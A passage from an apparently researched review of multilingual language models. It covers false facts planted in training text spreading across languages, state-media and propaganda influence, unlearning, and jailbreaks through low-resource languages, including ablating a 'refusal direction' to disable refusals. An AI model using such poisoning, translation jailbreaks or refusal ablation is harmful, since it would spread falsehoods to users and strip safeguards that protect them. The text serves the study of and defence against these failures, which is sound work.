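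This is an inference, because neither Blum nor Gaber planted statements that contradicted other training text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) partly supports it, reporting that false beliefs from further training in one language carried over to another, but less stably.

Even a model that stores facts separately for each language may carry a common error from one language into another that has little text on the subject. At the rate Gaber and colleagues measured in their 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 English pages with the wrong date for the bridge would have about as much influence in Arabic as 59 Arabic pages. If only a handful of Arabic pages mention the bridge, the English mistake could outweigh them.

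If languages share stored facts only partially, the wrong date should carry over more easily to Spanish and Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet, than to Hindi or Arabic. A failure that recurs mainly among languages with the same script would fit partial sharing, but it would also appear if Spanish and Indonesian websites had copied the English page and Hindi and Arabic ones hadn't.

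## Can an error be traced to documents in one language?

A model's answers can't show whether an error spread between languages inside the model or through copied web pages. To find out, some researchers remove facts from the training text, add false ones, or estimate which documents influenced an answer.

### Removing facts from one language

The most direct way to learn whether certain documents caused an answer is to train the model without them. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes such an experiment with English and Persian. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code, then trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English to preserve what it had already learned. They repeated the further training with different parts of the Persian text removed.

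They tested the models on 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. For each fact, the model had to rank the right answer above four plausible wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian when also correct in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% |
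| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% |

Removing random sentences did no harm, so the lower scores in the last two rows come from the missing facts, not from having less text. Removing only the sentences that named both Einstein and Princeton left much of the knowledge in place. The researchers suspect that the model connected the two across sentences, for example when one sentence names Einstein and the next says where "he" died. A search for sentences that state a wrong date would therefore miss some of the documents the model learned it from.

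When no Persian sentence named the subject, about a third of the improvement from Persian training remained. All of it was on facts the model got right in English. On facts it got wrong in English, it scored 24.4%, about the same as the model with no Persian training (24.1%). This is the pattern that transfer from English should produce, though the effect was small.

Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in English. Scores for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions were barely above the untrained baseline, while scores for those with 100,000 to 10 million reached 46–51%. An English mistake about a famous person might therefore carry over to Persian, but one about an obscure bridge probably wouldn't. The experiment covered only one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts, so transfer may well be greater in other models or language pairs.

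Easy tests can also exaggerate it. When the researchers drew the wrong answers at random, the score in the last row rose from 32.4% to 42.4%, because a Persian name is enough to rule out most cities outside Iran.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model for every suspicious page. Training data attribution tries to estimate what would happen instead. The influence of a training example on an output is the change in the model's error on that output if the example had been left out. A common estimate, called an influence function, is

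influence(z, q) ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

In this formula, z is the training example, q is a question with its answer, and z and q each have a gradient g, or parameter adjustment. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z also makes the answer to q more likely. H describes the curvature of the error around the model's final parameters. It is too large to compute for a language model, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

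Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, were the first to use attribution to study influence between languages. They trained XLM-R, an older model, to classify text, with 2,000 examples in each of five languages. For 25 test items per language, they found the 100 most influential training examples. They measured influence by adding up the similarity of the gradients over the course of training, leaving out H.

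In every language tested, many of the influential examples came from other languages, though for Korean, the least similar to the rest, most were Korean. Even when the researchers doubled the amount of data in one language, more than half of its most influential examples came from the others, except for Korean. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, about 60% of the influential examples from other languages were translations of influential examples in the test language. On PAWS-X, the paraphrase test, the share was 31–46%.

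The estimates had some basis, since retraining without the top 100 examples made the model less confident. But they depended heavily on what else was in the data. When the researchers left Korean out of training, only 5% of the examples that then mattered most for Korean were translations of the Korean examples that had mattered before. Choenni and colleagues studied only the final training for a task, and only items the model classified correctly, so their results don't show where errors come from.

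Tracing an error across languages is difficult in practice because the same content uses different words in each. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) splits the influence of one example on another into two parts. The direct part is large when both examples make the same output tokens more likely. An English example and its Chinese translation mostly involve different tokens, so this part is small even if they teach the same thing. The indirect part passes through the table that turns the model's internal vectors into token scores. If "bridge" and its Chinese equivalent have similar rows in that table, making one more likely also affects the other.

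Researchers tested this by using several methods to search a pool of Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish questions for the translations of an English question. The influence scores came from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| HyperINF, an influence function | 69.4% | 37.0% |
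| Ren and colleagues, direct part | 48.8% | 44.5% |
| Ren and colleagues, both parts | 62.5% | 60.0% |

Adding the indirect part helped on both sets, although HyperINF did better on the exam questions. Even the best methods missed three or four matches in ten. It is also easier to check whether a method found a translation than whether it found a cause, because a translated page may have had no effect on the answer.

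In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether influence functions find the documents a model learned a fact from. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. They then looked at the facts that only the first model had learned, because the removed sentences must have mattered for those.

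The results for facts were poor. At best, 26% of the ten training sentences that a method ranked highest for a fact named both parts of it, such as Paris and France. With the method that was most consistent across all the tests, 19% named both parts and another 66% named only one. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These rankings may be less wrong than they look. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could often get the answer from other text. It may have learned to associate Paris with France from thousands of sentences that never mention a capital. The filter may also have missed sentences that used another name for the same thing. In either case, the documents ranked as most influential for a wrong bridge date would mostly be pages that mention the bridge or the year. English has the most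 pages of both kinds, so the list could point to English even if the mistake came from a Hindi page.

### Adding falsehoods in one language

Researchers can avoid this search by planting an error themselves. For *Learn and Unlearn*, Lu and Koehn (2024) wrote false details into 100 news stories. One false detail was that some artworks in a museum exhibition contained subliminal messages. They trained Llama 3 8B on English articles with the true versions and on a fifth as many articles with the false details. The false articles were all in one language, and they repeated the training for each of nine languages. They then asked 100 questions in each language about the false details.

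When the question was in the same language as the false articles, the model repeated the falsehood at least 60 times out of 100. When the question and the articles were in different high-resource languages, such as German and French, it often did so more than 40 times. The questions were leading because they assumed there had been a "controversial discovery", but a model trained only on the true articles almost never produced the false details.

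The results for low-resource languages are less clear. Falsehoods in Hausa appeared in 82 answers to Hausa questions and in at most 11 answers in any other language. Yet the paper also reports that falsehoods from every language appeared in at least 20 answers to English questions, which contradicts the Hausa figures. The study is therefore better evidence for spread between high-resource languages than for spread from Hausa to English. The falsehood in the published example adds a detail that the true articles don't mention. One that contradicts them, such as a false date, might spread less.

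Unwanted behaviour can also carry over between languages, whether someone planted it deliberately or the model learned it from ordinary text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its Chinese answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, which share tokens with Chinese.

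Ordinary training data contains such text too. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text, matched state-coordinated media, as did up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media made up only 0.2% of Chinese pages in another collection, but it counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for matching wording on any site. Li, Haider and colleagues found much higher shares in some low-resource languages, including 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. In those languages, a few outlets could determine much of what a model learns about politics.

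Commercial models behave as would be expected if this text had influenced them. In a blind comparison, nine people rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These results are correlations, since nobody outside the companies can retrain the models without the state media. Together with the Llama experiment, they make training text a likely cause, but they don't show which documents are responsible.

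A falsehood can also enter the training text in many languages at once. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a pro-Russian network of more than 190 websites published over 3.6 million articles in several languages in 2024, apparently to influence AI training more than human readers. Such pages could produce the same failure in every language, as copied pages can. TildeOpen's developers responded by blocking propaganda sites in every language and also filtering Russian text by topic.

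### Removing knowledge after training

In unlearning, the reverse experiment, researchers train a finished model to stop producing certain content in one language, then check whether it still produces that content in others. If the model stores a falsehood once for all languages, removing it in one should remove it in the rest.

Lu and Koehn tried to remove their planted falsehoods by adjusting the model to minimise

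average error on text to keep − average error on text to forget

The second term rewards the model for predicting the false articles badly. When the falsehoods came from English articles, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers in all the languages. The table shows the results for falsehoods that came from another language.

| Language of unlearning | Questions in English | In the falsehood's language | In high-resource languages | In low-resource languages |
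|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller fall, some rises |
| The falsehood's language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Half of each | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

Lu and Koehn found a clue to this pattern in the language of the model's replies. When asked about a falsehood in a low-resource language, the model often answered partly in the language of the false articles. Questions in high-resource languages more often got English replies. In the low-resource case, the model seemed to be using knowledge still tied to the language of the articles. This suggests that the model could retrieve the falsehood in at least two ways, and that unlearning in one language blocked only one of them.

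They also tried unlearning in 20 languages unrelated to the falsehoods. False answers then became more common in the original languages, by 30% in English and 117% in low-resource languages. They concluded that unlearning had pushed the falsehoods into other languages. But the model had given fewer false answers in low-resource languages to begin with, so the 117% increase may be only a few answers.

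Removal usually seems to be incomplete. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script and found that unlearning in one language was equally effective in another less than 20% of the time. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) linked the spread of unlearning between languages to shared representations. The researchers asked questions in one language but told the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. The more this helped for a pair of languages, the more unlearning in one affected the other (a correlation of 0.50).

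Unlearning a fact in English may only stop the model from expressing it in English, while leaving intact a record that both languages share. So if the model can still state the fact in Hindi, it doesn't necessarily have a separate Hindi record.

The opposite result can also mislead. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), one method of unlearning in Arabic also damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the right answers, the model scored 0.596 on this knowledge in Arabic but 0.030 on average in other languages. If a falsehood disappears under those conditions, it is probably because the model can no longer answer much at all. Researchers need to check that related true facts survive in every language before they treat forgetting as a clue to how the model stores the falsehood.

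### When the sources disagree

Many AI assistants search the web before they answer, so a difference between languages may come from the documents they find rather than from training. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WALDO, a set of about 12,000 question-and-answer pairs based on Wikipedia. Each question is about a fact from the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition that is missing from the English article. The researchers gave eight models both articles and asked the question once in English and once in the other language. They used only questions that the model couldn't answer without the articles, about facts too recent for its training data.

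When the English article merely lacked the fact, the commercial models found it in the other article about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three small open models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English.

The researchers then created artificial conflicts between the real articles by having GPT-5.6 write a contradictory version of the fact, such as a different date, into the English one. All eight models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 56 percentage points more often when the question was in the language of the unaltered article than when it was in English. The same thing happened when the English article had the original fact and the other article had the contradictory version. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact in answer to 76.5% of the English questions but only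 20.4% of the others.

A model can give different answers in Korean and English even when it is working from the same documents, because it relies on a different document in each language. A Korean user may never learn of the conflicting English article. Additional training nearly eliminated the gap in the three open models, but it trained them to give the original fact, not to tell the user about the conflict.

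Models also have to weigh documents against what they already know. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, gave six models evidence that contradicted their correct answers about people, places and other named things. The models kept the correct answer only 13.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% on questions that required reasoning.

The language of the evidence affected how well it corrected a model's mistakes. Chinese, Japanese and Bengali evidence was much less effective on factual questions than on reasoning questions, while Icelandic and Swahili evidence worked about equally well on both. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how closely the languages are related. Script seems a better explanation, because Swahili isn't related to English but shares its Latin alphabet, and Chinese, Japanese and Bengali were the only languages tested that don't use that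 alphabet.

Language also affects which sources an assistant cites. When people asked about a country in its own language, 16.7% of the citations to its news outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English, according to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026). But a document's language doesn't reliably indicate its viewpoint. Russian and Ukrainian state media, for example, take opposing positions on Crimea in their English articles. In a test on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that giving a model articles from a country's state media moved the model's answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and written for foreigners.

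### When a different answer is not a failure

Some questions have different correct answers in different places. The voting age in national elections is 18 in Germany and 16 in Austria, and a question in German could be about either country. A model that answers with the rule of a country where the user's language is spoken may be making a sensible guess. A model that tells people in every language to dial 911 in an emergency has a language-invariant failure, because it gives everyone the same number and that number is wrong for most of them.

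Naming the country in the question helps to separate these cases. If the answers then agree, they had differed because the model inferred the user's location from the language. If they still differ, location can't explain the remaining difference.

Swiss referendums provide a natural version of this test, because the country, the law and the proposal are the same in all four national languages. The government writes the official information in each language, so poor machine translation is unlikely to explain a difference between languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, models read a short official summary of each of 48 proposals and had to vote yes or no. The table shows how often five of them voted yes.

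| Model | Same vote in all four languages | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral's 82% in Romansh excludes its many refusals. Counting them as "no" votes would lower the figure to about 48%, still far above its 17% in German.

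Swiss voters differ by language region, so a model that votes differently in each language might be reflecting the views of that language's speakers. But the study found that the gaps between the models' French and German votes did not match the gaps between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons (a correlation of −0.23, not statistically significant). With only 48 proposals, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but it would be hard to explain Llama's 94% in Italian as local opinion. Differences that large are better treated as failures, even though there is no correct vote.

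Grok nearly always voted no, so its high agreement, like that of the small Gemma model on MultiNLI, probably comes from a fixed habit. In German, it rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative choice.

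## Why does a model refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another?

A model that refuses to help with a crime when asked in English may answer the same request in Zulu. This language-dependent failure, like a failure to recall a fact, can arise at more than one step. The model may not recognise that the Zulu request is harmful, or it may recognise the harm and still not refuse.

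### Refusal rates by language

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 520 harmful requests in English and 12 other languages. They sorted the replies by hand into answers, refusals and unclear replies. A reply counted as unclear if it made no sense or neither helped nor refused. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
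|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |

Translation alone has become much less effective against commercial models since GPT-4. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent single requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. In 2023, other researchers had found that GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 83% of Swahili requests from the same collection.

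Every model gave the fewest harmful replies in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. The test used only 47 requests, chosen because machine translation handled them well, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Language had a clearer effect on how often the replies were nonsensical or irrelevant.

Small open models can have a much larger gap. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three of them in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl's archive and low-resource if less than 0.1%. The six low-resource languages were Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

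| Requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful: Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful: Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful: average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless: average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

In low-resource languages, the models were less able to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. They refused harmless requests slightly more often, so they had not simply become more willing to answer everything. In the worst cases, they refused both kinds at about the same rate. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so the harmful-request figure alone would make it look safer than it was.

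The amount of text in a language is at best a rough guide to how often a model refuses harmful requests in it. Gemma refused 86% of the harmful requests in Swahili, while Llama refused only 57% in Japanese and 51% in Korean. But the Llama figures depend heavily on which automatic judge decides what counts as a refusal. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and when they switched to PolyGuard, Llama's refusal rate rose to about 95% in both languages.

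The drop in low-resource languages is more reliable. PolyGuard doesn't cover those languages, but switching to a third judge, Qwen3Guard, changed each model's average in four of them by less than four points. Human labels matched GPT-4o-mini's on 92.5% of 600 replies in the six languages. Most of the mismatches were replies that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be slightly lower.

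### Unusable replies counted as safe

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving harmful help. In Hmong, GPT-4 failed on 95% of the requests if every reply other than a refusal counts as a failure, but on 29% if only harmful answers count. Most of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English, and in some languages it misread requests, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play.

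Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled replies as non-refusals, so a refusal rate of 43.9% doesn't mean that the models gave harmful help in the other 56.1% of cases. Many studies measure harmful answers instead, which has the opposite bias, because a model can seem safe when it has only failed to understand the request.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often models refuse a harmful request in one language and answer it in another. They gave ten models 296 harmful tasks in seven languages, each with a link to an English web page that would help with it. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then either refuse or answer.

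For the four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers after opening the page fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The models seemed safer in these languages, which they knew less well, because more of their answers were unusable. The estimated share of unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, while refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers.

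The researchers also asked the models to state in English what each request was for. The small models could do this for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0–48.4% of those in the four low-resource languages, depending on the language. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, harmful answers became less common only when the models had not understood the request, with the rate falling from 63.8% to 53.7%. When they had understood it, the rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. Even 53.7% is high for requests the models couldn't explain, perhaps because they could repeat harmful content from the English page.

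Nawal and colleagues then examined answers that a judge had rated as not harmful, to see how many were real refusals. The table shows the results for six of the languages.

| Share of non-harmful answers that were refusals | English | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Igbo | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 70% | 61% | 48% | 44% | 27% | 23% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 73% | 71% | 78% | 66% | 55% | 74% |
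| Four commercial models | 91% | 82% | 92% | 82% | 66% | 88% |

Only about a quarter of the small models' apparently safe answers in Igbo were refusals. An automatic judge classified the answers and no one checked them by hand, so the percentages are approximate. But the differences for the small models are too large to be explained by modest judging errors.

The commercial models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, understood most of the requests, but after opening the page they gave harmful answers more often in Chinese and Hindi (67.2%) and in the four low-resource languages (60.7%) than in English (46.5%). They also opened the page for more of the harmful requests in Igbo (73.3%) than in English (39.1%). They opened it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones less well in Igbo. Language can therefore still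 weaken the safeguards of a commercial model that uses tools, even if a translated request seldom succeeds in an ordinary chat. Harmful answers were common in every language partly because Nawal and colleagues chose pages that directly assisted the harmful task.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model gives a usable answer to a harmful request in Swahili, its behaviour doesn't show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but failed to refuse. The remedy depends on which failure occurred. A model that can't tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones needs to learn more about Swahili. If it can tell them apart, developers may only need to make it refuse the requests it recognises as harmful.

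To distinguish these explanations, researchers look for a harmfulness direction in the residual stream. They run the model on many harmful and many harmless prompts, record its vector at the end of each prompt, and average the two groups separately. The direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Any other prompt x then gets a harm score, which measures how far its vector h(x) extends along that direction:

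s(x) = h(x) · v

A high score on harmful prompts shows only a correlation, so researchers also need a causal test, such as activation patching. If the model stops refusing when researchers remove the vector's component along v, and refuses more when they increase it, then refusal depends on the direction v.

Some researchers call v a refusal direction instead, although they calculate it the same way. The calculation alone doesn't show which name is right, because in English a model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and hardly any harmless ones. A direction that separates the two groups could therefore represent the harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

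### A refusal direction that transfers

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether languages share this direction. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages. When they removed the English direction, models stopped refusing most harmful requests in the other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had nearly the same effect.

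Adding the English refusal direction had the opposite effect, with Gemma 2 9B answering almost no harmful requests in most languages. The directions for different languages were also close to parallel. These results are strong evidence that models use largely the same mechanism to refuse across languages, at least those in which they normally refuse, much as they share many ordinary concepts across languages.

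In Yoruba, the main exception, adding the English direction cut Gemma's harmful answers only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the mechanism transfers among "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

Even if a model uses the same refusal mechanism in every language, that mechanism often fails outside English. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages. In their plots, the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful ones it refused.

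They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups. For each prompt, it is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other prompts in the same group and b is the average distance to prompts in the other group. The average over all prompts is near 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap. The table compares this score with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B.

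| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

English fits the explanation because it has the best separation and the fewest harmful answers, but the other languages don't. Yoruba has better separation than German, yet Llama answered 24 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in German. Yoruba's separation score was also higher than German's in Qwen2.5 7B, and it was the lowest only in Gemma.

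Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight group, which raises the silhouette score even though the group lies close to the harmless prompts. If so, the score is a poor test of their explanation. They also caution that they looked at the point where the model triggers a refusal, and that the model must identify the harm before then.

### Readable harm without refusal

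Aziz and colleagues used the same three models and extended the same prompts to nine more languages. They calculated a single direction from ten high-resource languages. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and brought the refusal rate below 15% in the other two models, so refusal in those languages depended on it. They then used the direction to score prompts in the low-resource languages, which they had not used to calculate it.

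The measure of separation was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and the lowest were still well above chance. In some languages with a high AUC, the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

However, harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. This could prevent refusals even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses any prompt with a score above 6.

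| Language | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | AUC | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Swahili | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.51 |

Every harmful Swahili prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but none reaches the threshold of 6. If the threshold were lowered to 2.5, the model would refuse the harmful Swahili prompts and still answer the harmless ones, but it would also refuse a harmless English prompt that scores 3, so the threshold has to depend on the language.

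Aziz and colleagues used this idea to design a fix that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They trained a simple classifier on the model's vectors for prompts in high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. If the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful, they added the harmfulness direction while the model answered. Otherwise, they removed that direction to avoid unnecessary refusals.

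| Average for six low-resource languages | Harmful refused, before | After | Harmless refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

A few dozen examples can't have taught the models much Amharic or Khmer, so the models must already have had much of the information. Without any examples from the target language, the repair still helped Gemma and Qwen but made Llama worse. Llama refused only 24% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32.5% without the repair, so its scores in high-resource languages were a poor basis for setting the threshold in other languages.

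Even after the repair, Qwen and Llama refused far fewer harmful requests than they did in high-resource languages. The remaining failures fall into two groups.

| Harmful prompts still not refused | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier flagged it, but the model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 68% |

Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures occurred because the classifier missed the harm, while most of Qwen's occurred after the classifier had detected it. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts for Qwen. Qwen failed to refuse 52% of all harmful prompts even though the classifier had flagged them and the researchers had added the direction. These look like failures to act on detected harm, but the judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, so Qwen may instead have been unable to write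 a clear refusal in Amharic.

The paper's title is therefore too sweeping when it calls these failures of action and not of representation. The conclusion makes the narrower claim that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

### Separate steps in an Indian model

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) supports the distinction between recognizing a harmful request and acting on that recognition, using a different kind of model. The study tested Sarvam-30B, an open mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. The prompts were in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and each harmful prompt was paired with a similar harmless one.

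They calculated a harmfulness direction for each language from the prompts, and a separate refusal direction by comparing runs in which the model refused with runs in which it answered. In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in all six languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to them, and the change that accompanied a refusal was largest in the last layers.

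This means that the model represented harm in one form and produced the refusal in another. To test whether the representation of harm affects refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at every step of the model's reply. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages, but only 4% of the harmless requests. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, it refused only about 13% of the harmful requests.

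The experts most closely associated with harm also differed more between languages near the model's output. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap between the top ten in English and the top ten in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in the middle layers to 0.03 in the last layer. A shared harm signal may therefore pass through partly separate components before the model refuses, which would allow refusal to fail in one language alone. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this as a possible cause but didn't establish it.

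Recognition was somewhat stronger in English, however, where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as in the Indian languages. This resembles the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found. Adding the direction may have worked because it raised a weak signal to the strength that a refusal normally requires.

### Where transfer fails

Yoruba was the only language in Wang and colleagues' study with very little text, so it might have been an exception. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the study with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The model, Qwen2.5 14B, answered 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

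High starting rates make it hard to tell whether a direction has any effect. If removing a direction leaves a model answering 92% of the harmful requests in Tajik, that looks like a successful transfer until one notices that it answered 92% before. Ivanova corrected for this ceiling with

effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

where both terms are shares of harmful requests answered. The result is the fraction of the original refusals that disappeared. A value of 1 means that all of them depended on the direction, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model refused more than before.

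| Language the direction came from | Tested in English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction affected refusals in all four languages, while the Belarusian direction had a strong effect in two and a moderate effect in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This is convincing for Bashkir but slightly overstated for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English.

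The correction also exaggerates small changes when few refusals remain. The model refused only 8% of the harmful requests in Tajik, so a change of one percentage point counts as an effect of 0.125. The figure of −1.30 for Bashkir means only that refusals rose from about 12% to 28%.

The separation between harmful and harmless prompts matched behaviour better than in the earlier study. The silhouette score, which measures this separation, was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. On its own, this suggests that the model barely recognises harm in Bashkir and Tajik, but the failed transfer could have other causes.

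The result may partly reflect how researchers calculate the direction. Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova reused, discards harmful prompts that the model isn't inclined to refuse. In Bashkir that would be most of them, so the average may come from few examples and be noisy. The choice of layer may also matter. Ivanova compared the languages at layer 30, where the English signal is clear, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20–25. The model may represent harm in these languages at layers that the main test didn't cover.

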